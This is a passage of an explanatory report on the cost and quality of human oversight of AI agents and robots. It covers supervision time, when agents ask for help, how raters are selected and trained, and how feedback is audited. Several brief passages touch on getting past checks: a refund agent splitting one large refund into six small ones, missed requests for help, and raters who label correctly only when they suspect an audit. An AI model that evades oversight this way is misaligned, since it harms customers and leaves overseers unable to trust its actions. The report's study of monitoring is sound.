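These experiments measured the time spent labelling a game or a simulation. With a physical robot, people also have to set up the scene, put objects back and stand by in case something goes wrong. In November 2026, Zheng and colleagues reported that two operators worked four eight-hour days to record 600 robot demonstrations of household tasks. That is 2 × 4 × 8 = 64 person-hours, including preparation, resets and breaks.

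The robots then practised mostly by themselves. Starting from a policy trained on 300 of the demonstrations, four robots attempted the tasks while an AI agent checked their progress, stopped them when they were about to fail and helped them recover. One operator supervised all four robots. The team recorded 600 successful attempts in about six hours with one policy and about seven with another.

Zheng and colleagues count all the time the operator was assigned to supervise, even when she did not have to intervene. Six hours with four robots is therefore six person-hours, although it is 24 robot-hours. This seems right, since a person who has to be ready to step in can't do another job.

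Including the 32 hours assigned to the original 300 demonstrations, the total is 38 or 39 person-hours, about 40% less than the 64 hours for 600 demonstrations. The first policy also succeeded more often under familiar conditions, in 83% of attempts compared with 68% when the team trained it on 600 human demonstrations.

However, these totals cover only the initial demonstrations and the supervision of real robots. They exclude the time people spent reviewing and cleaning the recordings. The team also didn't log the time spent preparing and debugging the simulation that the method relies on. An organisation starting from nothing should expect to spend considerably more than 38 hours.

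The paper also claims that six hours of human effort produced data equivalent to 48 hours of human collection. The 48-hour figure is the number of new recordings (1,200, half of them simulated) multiplied by the average length of a human demonstration. It measures the amount of data, not the labour saved, as the paper's appendix explains.

Other robotics researchers report how often a person takes control, which can make supervision seem to take much less time. *UniIntervene* defines its intervention rate as the share of the robot's steps that a human controls. Its learned recovery system had a rate of 15%, against 34% for the standard method, HIL-SERL. Its successor, *UniIntervene++*, reports a rate of 0.77%, against 54% for HIL-SERL. At 0.77%, a person would control the robot for less than three minutes of a six-hour session. But the system still relies on human takeover as a safety backstop,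 so a supervisor who stayed throughout would have worked six hours by Zheng and colleagues' rule.

Intervention rates are also hard to compare between experiments. The two papers come from the same laboratory and use the same model of robot arm, but HIL-SERL's rate for wiping a whiteboard was 31% in one and 63% in the other. The operator and the set-up presumably have a large effect. Liu et al. designed their system to recover from failures without a person, but in the tests for *UniIntervene++* it had an intervention rate of 14% and succeeded less often than HIL-SERL.

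*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, points out that people may spend less time controlling a robot but more time labelling outcomes, auditing results and maintaining the automatic checkers. An organisation that measures only takeovers will miss this other work as takeovers become rare.

### Simulation and staged failures

Letting the agent practise in a simulation can save human time, because the simulation can run overnight with nobody present. Zheng and colleagues' simulation ran unattended for five hours and produced 600 recordings, though these helped less than the 600 real ones. Adding the simulated recordings to the 300 human demonstrations raised the first policy's success rate from 33% to 45%, and adding the real recordings as well raised it to 83%.

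Simulation also helped identify where the policy tended to fail before the real robots started work. Using rules for stepping in that it had first learned in simulation, the system reached 77% success after 80 real trials, compared with 75% after 100 without simulation. The saving is useful but modest, and it does not account for the time people spent building the simulation.

Staging failures could save far more time, because it lowers ρ directly. If the Pong researchers had raised the careful agent's failure rate from one in 100,000 observations back to one in 166, they would have cut the work about 600-fold. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that look for catastrophes early on, perhaps after practising this in a simulation. Xu and colleagues suggest using old records of accidents. The retailer could collect past cases of fraud, have staff invent new ones, and mix 120 of these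 cases into the agent's practice requests.

Saunders and colleagues also suggest having supervisors explain why an action is catastrophic. Each label would take longer, but the classifier might need fewer. None of this helps much with a failure that nobody has recorded or imagined, such as an agent waiting in the top corner of the screen.

### Asking for help only in unfamiliar situations

A supervisor could also do something else while the agent is in familiar situations, and return when it signals for help. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, she might come back only when the agent is about to enter a new room.

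Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when this can be safe. At each step their agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to keep the product of these probabilities high. This product falls quickly even when each risk is small. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps and less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000.

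Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, where knowing the right action in one section gives no clue about the others. If there are many more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them.

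An agent that rarely asks its mentor for help can still be safe if two conditions hold. An action that the mentor considers right in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar situations, and the mentor's way of deciding must be simple enough to learn from examples. The agent asks at random occasionally, and whenever its situation is very different from those in which it has seen the mentor choose the action it is considering. Over time, both the share of steps on which it asks and its extra risk compared with the mentor fall towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to agents whose actions can permanently change their surroundings and that must also earn a high reward.

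The guarantee may save very little time in practice. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the 2024 paper's upper limit on the share of steps with a request falls in proportion to

T^(−1/(4n + 2))

where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. With one feature, the limit falls to a tenth of its starting value over a million steps. With ten features, it falls only to 72%. A real agent may ask much less often than the limit allows, but then the evidence that it is safe has to come from testing.

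In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), an agent that decided when to ask a human to take over performed about as well after 5,000 steps as one trained under continuous supervision.

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, trained the agent and its supervisor together. At each step the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the supervisor chooses whether to trust it or check. A correction happens only if the agent asks and the supervisor checks. They share one reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and checking, so the best strategy is to ask and check only at dangerous moments.

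The first test was in a simple grid world, with lava added to the corridors that an agent had already learned to follow. Training reduced unsafe actions from about 15% to zero. The agent asked and the supervisor checked about half the time at the start, and 28% of the time by the end.

A second test used 144 office and household tasks that involved software tools. In each task, the user had left out something important. For example, one user asked for a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without giving an amount or saying whether to buy or sell. After training, the agent asked for help in 99.4% of risky situations, and the supervisor checked 99.8% of the time. In safe situations, these rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. These are averages over ten training runs, and in one run the agent asked for help in 19% of safe situations.

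However, no human took part in either test. The supervisor was a simple trained policy in the grid world and a language model in the second test. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that they still need to test the method with real people, who get tired and may misjudge what they see. The researchers had also marked the risky situations in advance, and the agent learned when to ask by making unsafe choices in simulation.

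Even so, the numbers give an idea of how much time the retailer might save. Suppose 100 of its 2,000 weekly requests are risky. At these rates, the agent would ask about 99 of the risky ones and 74 of the others. At 30 seconds each, a clerk would spend about an hour and a half a week on them, instead of almost 17 hours checking every request. But the agent would handle about 30 risky requests a year without asking, and although some of those decisions would turn out fine, no clerk would be checking for the ones that didn't.

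Agents without special training have been much worse at asking. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five important facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated human. Of four leading models from early 2026, the best asked about 61% of these facts in the database tasks and the worst asked about 14%. None reached 40% in the programming tasks. The models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when given all the information, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for the missing facts.

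The researchers chose gaps that an agent could not fill by guessing, so everyday tasks may be easier. Newer models may also do better. When the researchers trained a smaller model by rewarding it for asking about real gaps without too many needless questions, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including tasks of a type it had not trained on.

All these ways of saving time can let a catastrophe happen if a needed request for help is missed. Overman and Bayati deliberately gave their supervisor no way to step in unless the agent asked. Saunders and colleagues argue that a system for deciding when to call a person must have no false negatives, meaning that for every new kind of catastrophe, it must either block the action itself or make sure that someone is watching.

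Checking for false negatives takes human time too. If someone examines 3,000 risky cases and finds that the agent asked for help in every one, the retailer can be about 95% confident that the agent misses fewer than one risky case in 1,000. But if only one request in 20 is risky, someone has to go through 60,000 requests to find those 3,000 cases, which takes 500 hours at 30 seconds each. The retailer would have to repeat at least some of this work after retraining the agent.

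Saunders and colleagues suggest blocking every unfamiliar action until a person has reviewed it, if the task can wait. The supervisor then doesn't have to be on duty all the time, but the system still has to recognise which actions are unfamiliar. This would suit refunds, since most customers can wait an hour for a decision. The supervisor of a self-driving car has to be watching before anything goes wrong, because a car in traffic can't wait for a review.

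## Who is qualified to supervise, and how are they chosen and trained?

To be qualified, a supervisor must know the task and how the particular agent fails, and must have the authority to stop it and the time and support to use that authority. A clerk who has handled returns for ten years knows shoes and the retailer's policy, but she may still supervise the refund agent badly because she has never seen it split a large refund into six small ones, or because she needs her manager's permission to switch it off.

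Knowledge of the task is the easiest qualification to test. The retailer can give a candidate 50 old requests with known outcomes and count her mistakes. That count is better evidence of her knowledge than her years of service. A test for people who will supervise robots should also cover the controls.

People don't learn how the agent fails just by doing the job themselves. Similarly, a driving licence doesn't show that a safety driver knows when the current software brakes late. The retailer could show a candidate 20 recent decisions by the current version of the agent, five of them wrong, and ask which ones she would have blocked. It would have to repeat the test whenever an update noticeably changes the agent's behaviour, because a pass on the old version is weak evidence that she can spot the new version's mistakes.

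A manager can use an unannounced drill to test whether a supervisor really has the authority her job description gives her to stop the agent. The manager asks her to halt it and times how long both the payments and the training take to stop. If she has to phone someone first, that person holds the authority. Supervisors will also hesitate to stop the agent if the last one who did so needlessly was penalized, for example by losing a bonus.

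A full check of the week's requests, at 30 seconds each, takes almost 17 hours. A supervisor who gets only eight hours has about 14 seconds per request, and knowing the policy well won't make up for that. She also needs someone to ask about hard cases and someone to relieve her. Raters need less authority, because no customer is waiting, but they do need permission to skip cases they can't judge, as Christiano and colleagues' raters had. Otherwise, their guesses go into the training data as if they were judgments.

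### What the rater's judgment is for

The knowledge a rater needs depends on why the organisation wants her judgment. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

When raters act as an extension of the designers, they apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. The organisation should pick people who judge as the designers would, and it can overrule them freely. When raters provide evidence, they tell the designers something the designers don't know. If that is a fact, the raters need expertise. If it is what a community thinks, they need to be a fair sample of the community or unusually good at judging its views. When raters have authority, they settle a question on behalf of a population because of who they are. They have to be a random or representative group, and the designers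 have to accept the result even when they dislike it.

When a medical agent tells a patient how much of a medicine to take, the answer is right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, so Coyne treats dosage as a matter of evidence. The designers have no special knowledge of dosage, so the organisation needs people who do, such as pharmacists. Choosing raters who agree with the designers would only spread the designers' mistakes, and a public vote doesn't determine whether a dose is safe. If two pharmacists disagree, one of them is probably wrong, or the question leaves out something they need, such as the patient's weight.

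Even when a political question has a factual answer, experts may not be the right people to decide how a chatbot should handle it. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. He treats this choice as a matter of authority because it raises questions of democratic legitimacy. A political scientist would be no better qualified than anyone else to make it. The raters should be a cross-section of the public, and dropping those who disagree with the majority would make the group unrepresentative.

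One objection is that nobody elected these raters. Coyne replies that some philosophers think random selection can give a group the standing to decide for everyone, and that a company can agree to be bound by the group's decisions, much as governments set up independent agencies. This works only if the company gives up its veto. If it keeps one, the raters' decisions are only advice, though they may still be useful evidence of what the public wants. Coyne also accepts that the raters' discretion should have limits, since a majority vote would not make a false answer about the election true.

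Refunds are mostly a matter of extension. Coyne doesn't discuss refunds, but he gives "Which best fits company policy?" as the kind of question that suits this role. Within the law, the head of customer service decides whether the retailer takes back shoes after 40 days, so clerks who rate the agent should answer as she would. Even a thoughtful clerk is unsuitable if she keeps applying her own more generous rule. But whether a sole has come unglued or worn through is a question of fact, which an experienced clerk may judge better than the head of customer service.

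One refund can therefore need two kinds of judgment. Coyne recommends collecting them separately, with different raters and instructions, instead of asking one group whether a reply is good overall. This costs more, and it doesn't settle how to combine the results when they conflict. But a rater who is told only to choose the more helpful reply, as is usual, may choose what she prefers, what the company would prefer or what she thinks most people want, and the reward model then learns a mixture of these. Coyne suspects that this partly explains why raters often disagree.

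He also warns that if a company presents its raters as independent but selects them for agreeing with it, the company can appear to share blame with people who had very little say.

### Two ways of choosing raters in 2022

OpenAI screened its contractors for agreement with its own researchers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the selection for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates came from the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and faced four tests:

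- flagging sensitive text, such as toxic, sexual or political material
- ranking several replies to the same request by quality
- writing replies to delicate requests, which the researchers scored from one to seven
- saying which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge

The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own labels on the flagging and ranking tests, and an average score of six on the writing test, but did not apply these cutoffs strictly. Coyne classes the project as extension, and its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. He thinks the fourth test doesn't belong, because it tests for knowledge the researchers lacked.

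Raters who passed these tests still needed guidance on how to judge some replies. Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. They also revised the instructions during the project. A rater who kept following the first version could make mistakes, so training had to continue after selection.

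Anthropic selected workers by their writing. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its replies well. They invited experienced US workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read samples of those workers' conversations and kept working with the ones whose writing was most sophisticated and varied.

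The researchers did not screen anyone for agreement. When they checked later, they had agreed with crowdworkers on only about 63% of choices between two replies, compared with 50% expected by chance. If the crowdworkers' job was to reproduce the researchers' judgments, this is a poor result. Coyne classes the project as evidence, which would make some of the disagreement informative, because the researchers let crowdworkers define "helpful" and "harmful" themselves and hoped to benefit from diverse views.

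Some of it was plain error, though. Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Checking a link takes no expertise, so these raters probably lacked time or a clear instruction to check. Even so, reward models trained on the choices of these loosely selected crowdworkers did far better than plain language models on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

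### Training 3,600 people to give their own opinion

Anthropic's 2022 dataset had 115 raters, 28 of whom supplied most of the comparisons. In 2025, researchers at Meta collected feedback from a much larger and more varied group. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents the resulting dataset, Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

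People were told to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company might want, and they chose among four replies to each request. A representative group can only choose among the replies it is shown. In a survey of 15,000 people, the values expressed in 21 language models' English replies covered only 41% of people's preferences. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a model write several replies at once that expressed different values.

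Everyone first completed ten training tasks with the same structure as the real ones. Attention tests, in which only one of the four replies was relevant to the request, made up 9.4% of tasks. For example, a request for a school science essay might come with an essay, a recipe, a joke and a reply about booking a cruise. The team removed anyone who failed two or more attention tests. People also had to explain their choices in writing, and auditors graded a sample of the explanations.

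People trained in groups of 500 who shared a country and language. A group could start the real work only after it had passed 85% of its attention tests and 85% of its graded explanations were rated medium quality or better. During the real work, people explained 28% of their choices. The team removed those who kept giving poor explanations, pasted in text or seemed to be using AI to write it. In all, it removed more than 350 people.

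The attention tests alone would have been a weak filter, so the written explanations presumably did much of the screening. Tests made up 9.4% of tasks, so a trainee saw about one, on average, in ten training tasks. If the tests were placed at random, a person who clicked replies at random would have failed two or more during training only about 15% of the time. A group in which one person in five clicked at random could also have reached the 85% pass mark if everyone else passed every test.

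Attention tests suit a project about opinions because they check whether people have read the replies, not which views they hold. The written explanations are harder to defend. People had to write them in English so that the auditors could read them, and the instructions were also in English. A Hindi speaker with clear preferences but weak English might look careless. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not represent people who speak no English, and that the English requirement may have excluded people with less education.

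The team also struggled to recruit a representative group, although the supplier paid between $28 and $90 an hour depending on country and education. In India, 69% of participants were men and only 4% were over 55. Older people in general had trouble with the software and needed help by video call. After a second round of recruitment, the team selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education. Claims that a panel of raters represents the public deserve some scepticism if even a company the size of Meta finds this hard.

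### The market for paid specialists

Training agents to do professional work has created demand for people who can say what good work looks like. A 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), reports that AI companies have paid billions of dollars in total for professionals to write detailed criteria for work such as financial analysis and advertising.

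Much of this work goes through intermediaries. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment platform for software engineers, then switched to finding professionals who could produce training data when AI developers asked for them. By 2025 investors valued it at $10 billion. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), Mercor and similar platforms place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes the business as both lucrative and bleak.

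Advertised pay varies widely. Recruiters offered civil rights attorneys the $400 an hour in the PYMNTS headline. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, compares what platforms advertised in early December 2026 for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents. The best-paying platform offered $300 an hour and the worst-paying $24. Advertisements don't show how many hours people get, so a high rate may still mean a low income. Someone who gets only two eight-hour days of work in a fortnight, at $45 an hour, averages $9 an hour over 80 working hours.

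Katya, a former journalist and marketing writer, had a similar experience. 凤凰网 identifies her by a pseudonym because she feared retaliation. She had lost work to AI when Mercor offered her a job. An AI interviewer asked her specific questions about her career. She then had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

Katya joined several hundred people who were writing sample requests, ideal replies and long lists of criteria. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. She enjoyed the work, thought it paid well, and was counting on the money to rent a flat. After two days the project stopped without warning, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over.

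Mercor sent its next offer on a Sunday evening, and the training call began 45 minutes after she signed. The job was to rate conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. She was afraid of losing this job too, so she worked until she had to sleep.

This is one person's account, so it can't show how common such treatment is, but it does show how working conditions can make a supervisor less qualified. Nobody told Katya whose model she was training or what it was for, so she had little chance to learn how it fails. A tired person who fears losing her job is also less likely to report that a criterion makes no sense. The background check and monitoring software test her identity and activity, not the quality of her judgments.

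The suppliers stress their experts' impressive careers, and Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. That figure shows that people want the work, but not how long a typical project lasts. A proposed class action filed in California in May 2025 alleges that Surge AI, a competitor, wrongly treated its raters as contractors instead of employees. By November 2026, no ruling or settlement had become public.

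Earlier projects give a somewhat better picture, though it comes from the organisations that hired the raters. Most of the 19 contractors who answered Ouyang and colleagues' survey enjoyed the task and thought the pay fair, though some found it repetitive. Bai and colleagues kept in touch with their regular crowdworkers through a chat channel, and raised their pay when the workers pointed out that a slower model made their work take longer. The same project asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies and pick the worse of two, which meant reading both. Raters who do this work need different support from those who compare harmless replies.

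### Do experts give better feedback than trained lay people?

A direct test would be to have experts and trained lay people judge the same work, train one agent on each set of judgments and compare the agents. The InstructGPT, Anthropic and Community Alignment projects did not do this, so their evidence is indirect.

Bai and colleagues paid professional writers to compose high-quality replies and asked crowdworkers to compare them with the model's. The crowdworkers preferred the model's replies 57% of the time. This could mean that the model wrote better or that the crowdworkers missed what the professionals did well, and the researchers advise caution. The test also doesn't show how well the professionals would judge replies, because they only wrote them.

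Experts can instead set the standard that lay people learn. Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, had 64 fluent English speakers judge AI-written advice on short stories. The researchers used these judgments to evaluate models rather than train them, but the preparation would suit either purpose. Participants took a tutorial, then had to pass a quiz on three stories that experts had already judged. After every batch, the researchers looked for people who were unusually fast or often disagreed with others, and graded their work by hand. They had other people redo about 360 of the roughly 5,760 judgments.

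The trained participants agreed fairly well on whether advice was specific to the story, with an agreement statistic of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The statistic was only 0.15 for whether a story needed any changes at all. Rashkin and colleagues attribute this low agreement to the question being subjective. Professional editors might disagree about it just as much.

For questions of fact, an organisation can also ask several lay people and take the majority view. If each is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of nine is right 90% of the time. At the lowest Community Alignment rate of $28 an hour, nine people cost $252, compared with $400 for one attorney. But if each is right only 40% of the time, because the correct answer looks wrong to someone without training, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time, and adding more people lowers that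 figure further.

Different people's errors also may not be independent, because people who all skip the same check will make the same mistake, as the crowdworkers did with broken links. A better instruction would have fixed that more cheaply than hiring experts. But when the answer depends on knowledge that takes years to acquire, such as how two medicines interact, there is little alternative to paying someone who has it.

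Experts have no such advantage in judging what the public prefers, and they can be worse at it if their training has given them unusual tastes. They are also not always consistent, as Amin and colleagues noted of skilled operators correcting a robot. The retailer could test in a few weeks whether experience helps with its own task. It could have experienced clerks and newly trained students judge the same 200 damage claims from photographs, then check their judgments against the shoes when they arrive at the warehouse.

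## How can an organisation check that the feedback is good?

When returned shoes reach the warehouse, the retailer learns whether the rater who judged them from photographs was right. Most feedback is never tested this way. For example, no later event will prove that one reply to an angry customer was fairer than another. Auditors therefore have to use indirect evidence, mainly how well raters do on cases with known answers and how often they agree with each other and with their own earlier judgments.

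### An audit from start to finish

Suppose the retailer has 20 raters who together compare 10,000 pairs of replies in a month. The audit starts with a log that records, for each comparison, who judged it, how long they took, which reply appeared first on screen, which version of the agent wrote the replies and which version of the instructions applied. The version of the instructions is easy to overlook, but an auditor who can't see it will mark careful raters down. For example, if the head of customer service extended the return period from 30 days to 60 on 12 March, a rater who favoured refusing a 45-day-old claim was right on 11 March but wrong on 13 March.

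The retailer then mixes in control items, which are tasks with known correct answers. If they make up 5% of the work, a rater sees about 20 of them in 400 comparisons. With a pass mark of 16, someone who guesses has less than a 1% chance of passing, and someone who is right 95% of the time has less than a 1% chance of failing. But someone who is right only 80% of the time passes 63% of the time. Control items therefore catch people who aren't trying, but don't reliably separate good raters from mediocre ones. A guesser will also have judged 400 pairs before she fails, so the retailer should keep a new rater's work out of training until she has passed. It should also replace the items regularly, since raters may recognise them and tell each other the answers.

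The system sends 10% of the pairs to a second rater without telling her that a colleague has already judged them. Some weeks later, it also returns a few to the first rater with the two replies in the opposite order. When two raters disagree, a senior rater decides without knowing who chose what, and writes down why they disagreed. One rater may have made a mistake, such as misreading the delivery date. If the instructions don't make clear whether a scuff counts as damage, the head of customer service has to settle the question, since retraining raters would not resolve it. Raters then have to redo the affected pairs. If both raters understood the case but prefer different tones, there may be nothing to fix.

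If raters disagree on a fifth of the pairs that two of them judged, all this adds about 1,700 judgments to the month's 10,000.

A rater whose mistakes all concern worn soles probably needs half an hour studying the returns policy. A rater who makes mistakes on all kinds of cases should stop rating, and the auditor then has to check what effect her earlier labels had. The auditor can use the log to find which reward model was trained on them and which versions of the agent were trained with that reward model. The retailer can then fit a second reward model without her labels and compare the two on a fixed set of cases. If the scores barely differ, her labels did little harm. If the old model gives higher scores to refunding shoes with worn soles and the new one gives higher scores to refusing, the agent has probably learned to refund them.

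Deleting the labels doesn't undo this, because training has already changed the agent's network. The retailer has to either retrain an earlier version of the agent or keep training the current one with the corrected reward model, and then test the result on worn soles. This can be well worth the effort, since correcting a small set of labels in the Road Runner experiment cut the agent's deaths twentyfold.

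### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who both choose reply A most of the time will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each choose A on 70 of 100 pairs, and they agree on 80. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose A on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs and both would choose B on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is then

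(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 = 0.52

The raters achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance. When there are more than two raters, or some skip items, auditors often use Krippendorff's alpha, which they can interpret in much the same way.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is rare. Suppose two raters check 100 decisions for harmful payouts and each flags five. If they flag only one decision in common, they hardly agree on the cases that matter most, yet they still agree on 92 of the 100 decisions. Chance agreement is 0.905, so kappa is only 0.16.

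Raters can agree often and still be wrong. If two raters make independent mistakes, they will agree on about 80% of pairs whether each is right 89% of the time or wrong 89% of the time, so the agreement rate doesn't show which is the case. Raters wouldn't be wrong that often by chance, but they could be if they had learned the same mistaken rule. For example, if the retailer's trainer wrongly tells all 20 raters that returns need the original box, they may all reject every claim without one, with a kappa of 1. Only control items written by someone who knows the policy would reveal the error.

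An organisation can also raise its agreement statistic by discarding the pairs on which people disagreed. This is sometimes reasonable, but it doesn't improve anyone's judgment. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for reward models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students in computer science wrote the criteria, and each judged every pair independently. The team dropped 23% of the items because the criteria were invalid and then 15% because the judgments conflicted, which left 3,725 pairs. In total, the team removed 38% of the items if both percentages refer to the original set, or about 35% if the 15% refers to what remained after the first cut.

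A test needs clear answers, so removing this many items makes sense there. But an agreement statistic calculated afterwards measures agreement only on the easy cases. Readers should ask how many items the organisation removed first, and expect the agent to meet the hard cases anyway.

### What wrong labels do to the reward model

Suppose 90% of raters really prefer reply A, but 10% of all labels get flipped at random because raters misclick or are tired. Of 100 labels, 81 of the 90 for A stay the same and one of the ten for B flips to A, so the preference for A appears to be 82%.

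The preference formula turns a share p into a reward gap of ln(p / (1 − p)). The true gap is ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20, but the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.82 / 0.18) = 1.52, which is almost a third smaller. The loss is greater for stronger preferences. If 99% of raters prefer A, the gap falls from 4.60 to 2.11. With this much noise, the learned gap cannot exceed 2.20, because even a unanimous preference looks like 90%. The reward model would therefore most understate the severity of mistakes that every rater condemns, such as refunding the wrong customer.

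Random flips don't change which reply wins, since a preference above 50% stays above 50%. The retailer can compensate for them by collecting more comparisons (about 56% more to detect a slight preference with the same confidence) or by including an error rate in the formula, as Christiano and colleagues did when they assumed that raters sometimes answer at random. If the retailer knows that the rate is 10%, the fitted gap returns to 2.20.

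Errors that all favour the same answer do more harm than random ones. Suppose 45% of careful judgments favour paying a certain kind of claim and 55% favour refusing it. If 10% of the labels come from people who choose "pay" without reading, the share for paying rises to 0.9 × 45% + 10% = 50.5%. Most labels now favour paying, and more data of the same kind will only make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong answer.

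### How many labels to check

If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen labels and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. This is because, if 1% of labels were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 without an error would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For a sample of another size with no errors, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of labels checked. One error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

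Auditing a random sample is cheap and useful, but a 1% error rate still means 100 wrong labels among the month's 10,000, and they could all concern the same kind of claim. The sample will also usually miss rare errors. If two labels in 10,000 are badly wrong, a sample of 300 has a 6% chance of including either. To show that fewer than one label in 10,000 is wrong, the auditor would need to check about 30,000 without finding an error, three times as many as the retailer collects in a month. It makes more sense to separately check every comparison that involves a large payout, and to keep the random sample for estimating the overall error rate.

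The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises an error when she sees one, and that the labels she checks are as likely to be wrong as the rest. The second assumption may not hold if someone is mislabelling on purpose, because that person can label correctly whenever they suspect a check.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

All these methods assume that raters have a judgment, even if they report it badly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often have no judgment to report. They draw on 60 years of opinion-survey research, in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave answers that barely matched, apparently because they answered without having a settled opinion.

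Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in two public collections of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, which both use a 100-point scale. They compared pairs of ratings that one person had given to identical or very similar items, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on more than half of their pairs, much higher than the overall 20%, presumably because a few consistent raters supplied many of the pairs.

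In 44 of the PRISM cases, somebody had scored exactly the same exchange differently on separate occasions. The paper sorts them by likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | A greeting answered with a greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Ask the question better, and interpret with caution |
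| Fault in the task or in reading it | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | Keep |

These 44 cases were all already inconsistent, so the table doesn't mean that most ratings reflect no opinion. Sorting them also involves judgment, and a rater who gives "Hello" a 10 one day and 100 another may not care. Inconsistent ratings of greetings are harmless, since no one needs a preference about them.

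PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, had more worrying results. When two requests meant the same thing but were worded differently, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100, the maximum, to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a more technically worded version of the same request. An agent that learned from her ratings would refuse or help depending on the wording. However, the test used only seven pairs of requests, and only three of those pairs had the same meaning.

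The less consistent half of the raters were also more lenient, rating requests 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. So the inconsistency isn't random noise that averages out, at least in this collection.

This doesn't prove that the stricter verdicts are right. A rater who gives every request 100 never contradicts herself, while one who uses the middle of the scale can vary more in her scores, so part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the scale. Removing raters also leaves fewer votes per request, so some close verdicts would flip no matter which raters were removed. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering raters this way produces a better reward model. The retailer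 could find out by fitting one model with the inconsistent raters' verdicts and one without them, then testing both on claims whose correct outcome it knows.

The retailer couldn't have predicted which raters would be inconsistent. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, and it persisted among people who passed attention checks. An organisation can find it only by asking people the same thing twice. Most widely used collections of feedback don't allow this check, because the same person rarely rates the same output again. Planning for repeat ratings adds little work. If each of the retailer's 20 raters judges 15 old pairs again every month, that is 300 extra comparisons a month.

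### Disagreement worth keeping

One objection is that raters who disagree may both be right about what they want, so an organisation that treats disagreement as error will train its agent to ignore some of the people it serves. Some customers want an apology first and others want the money first, so if three of five raters prefer the reply that leads with the money, the other two haven't made a mistake.

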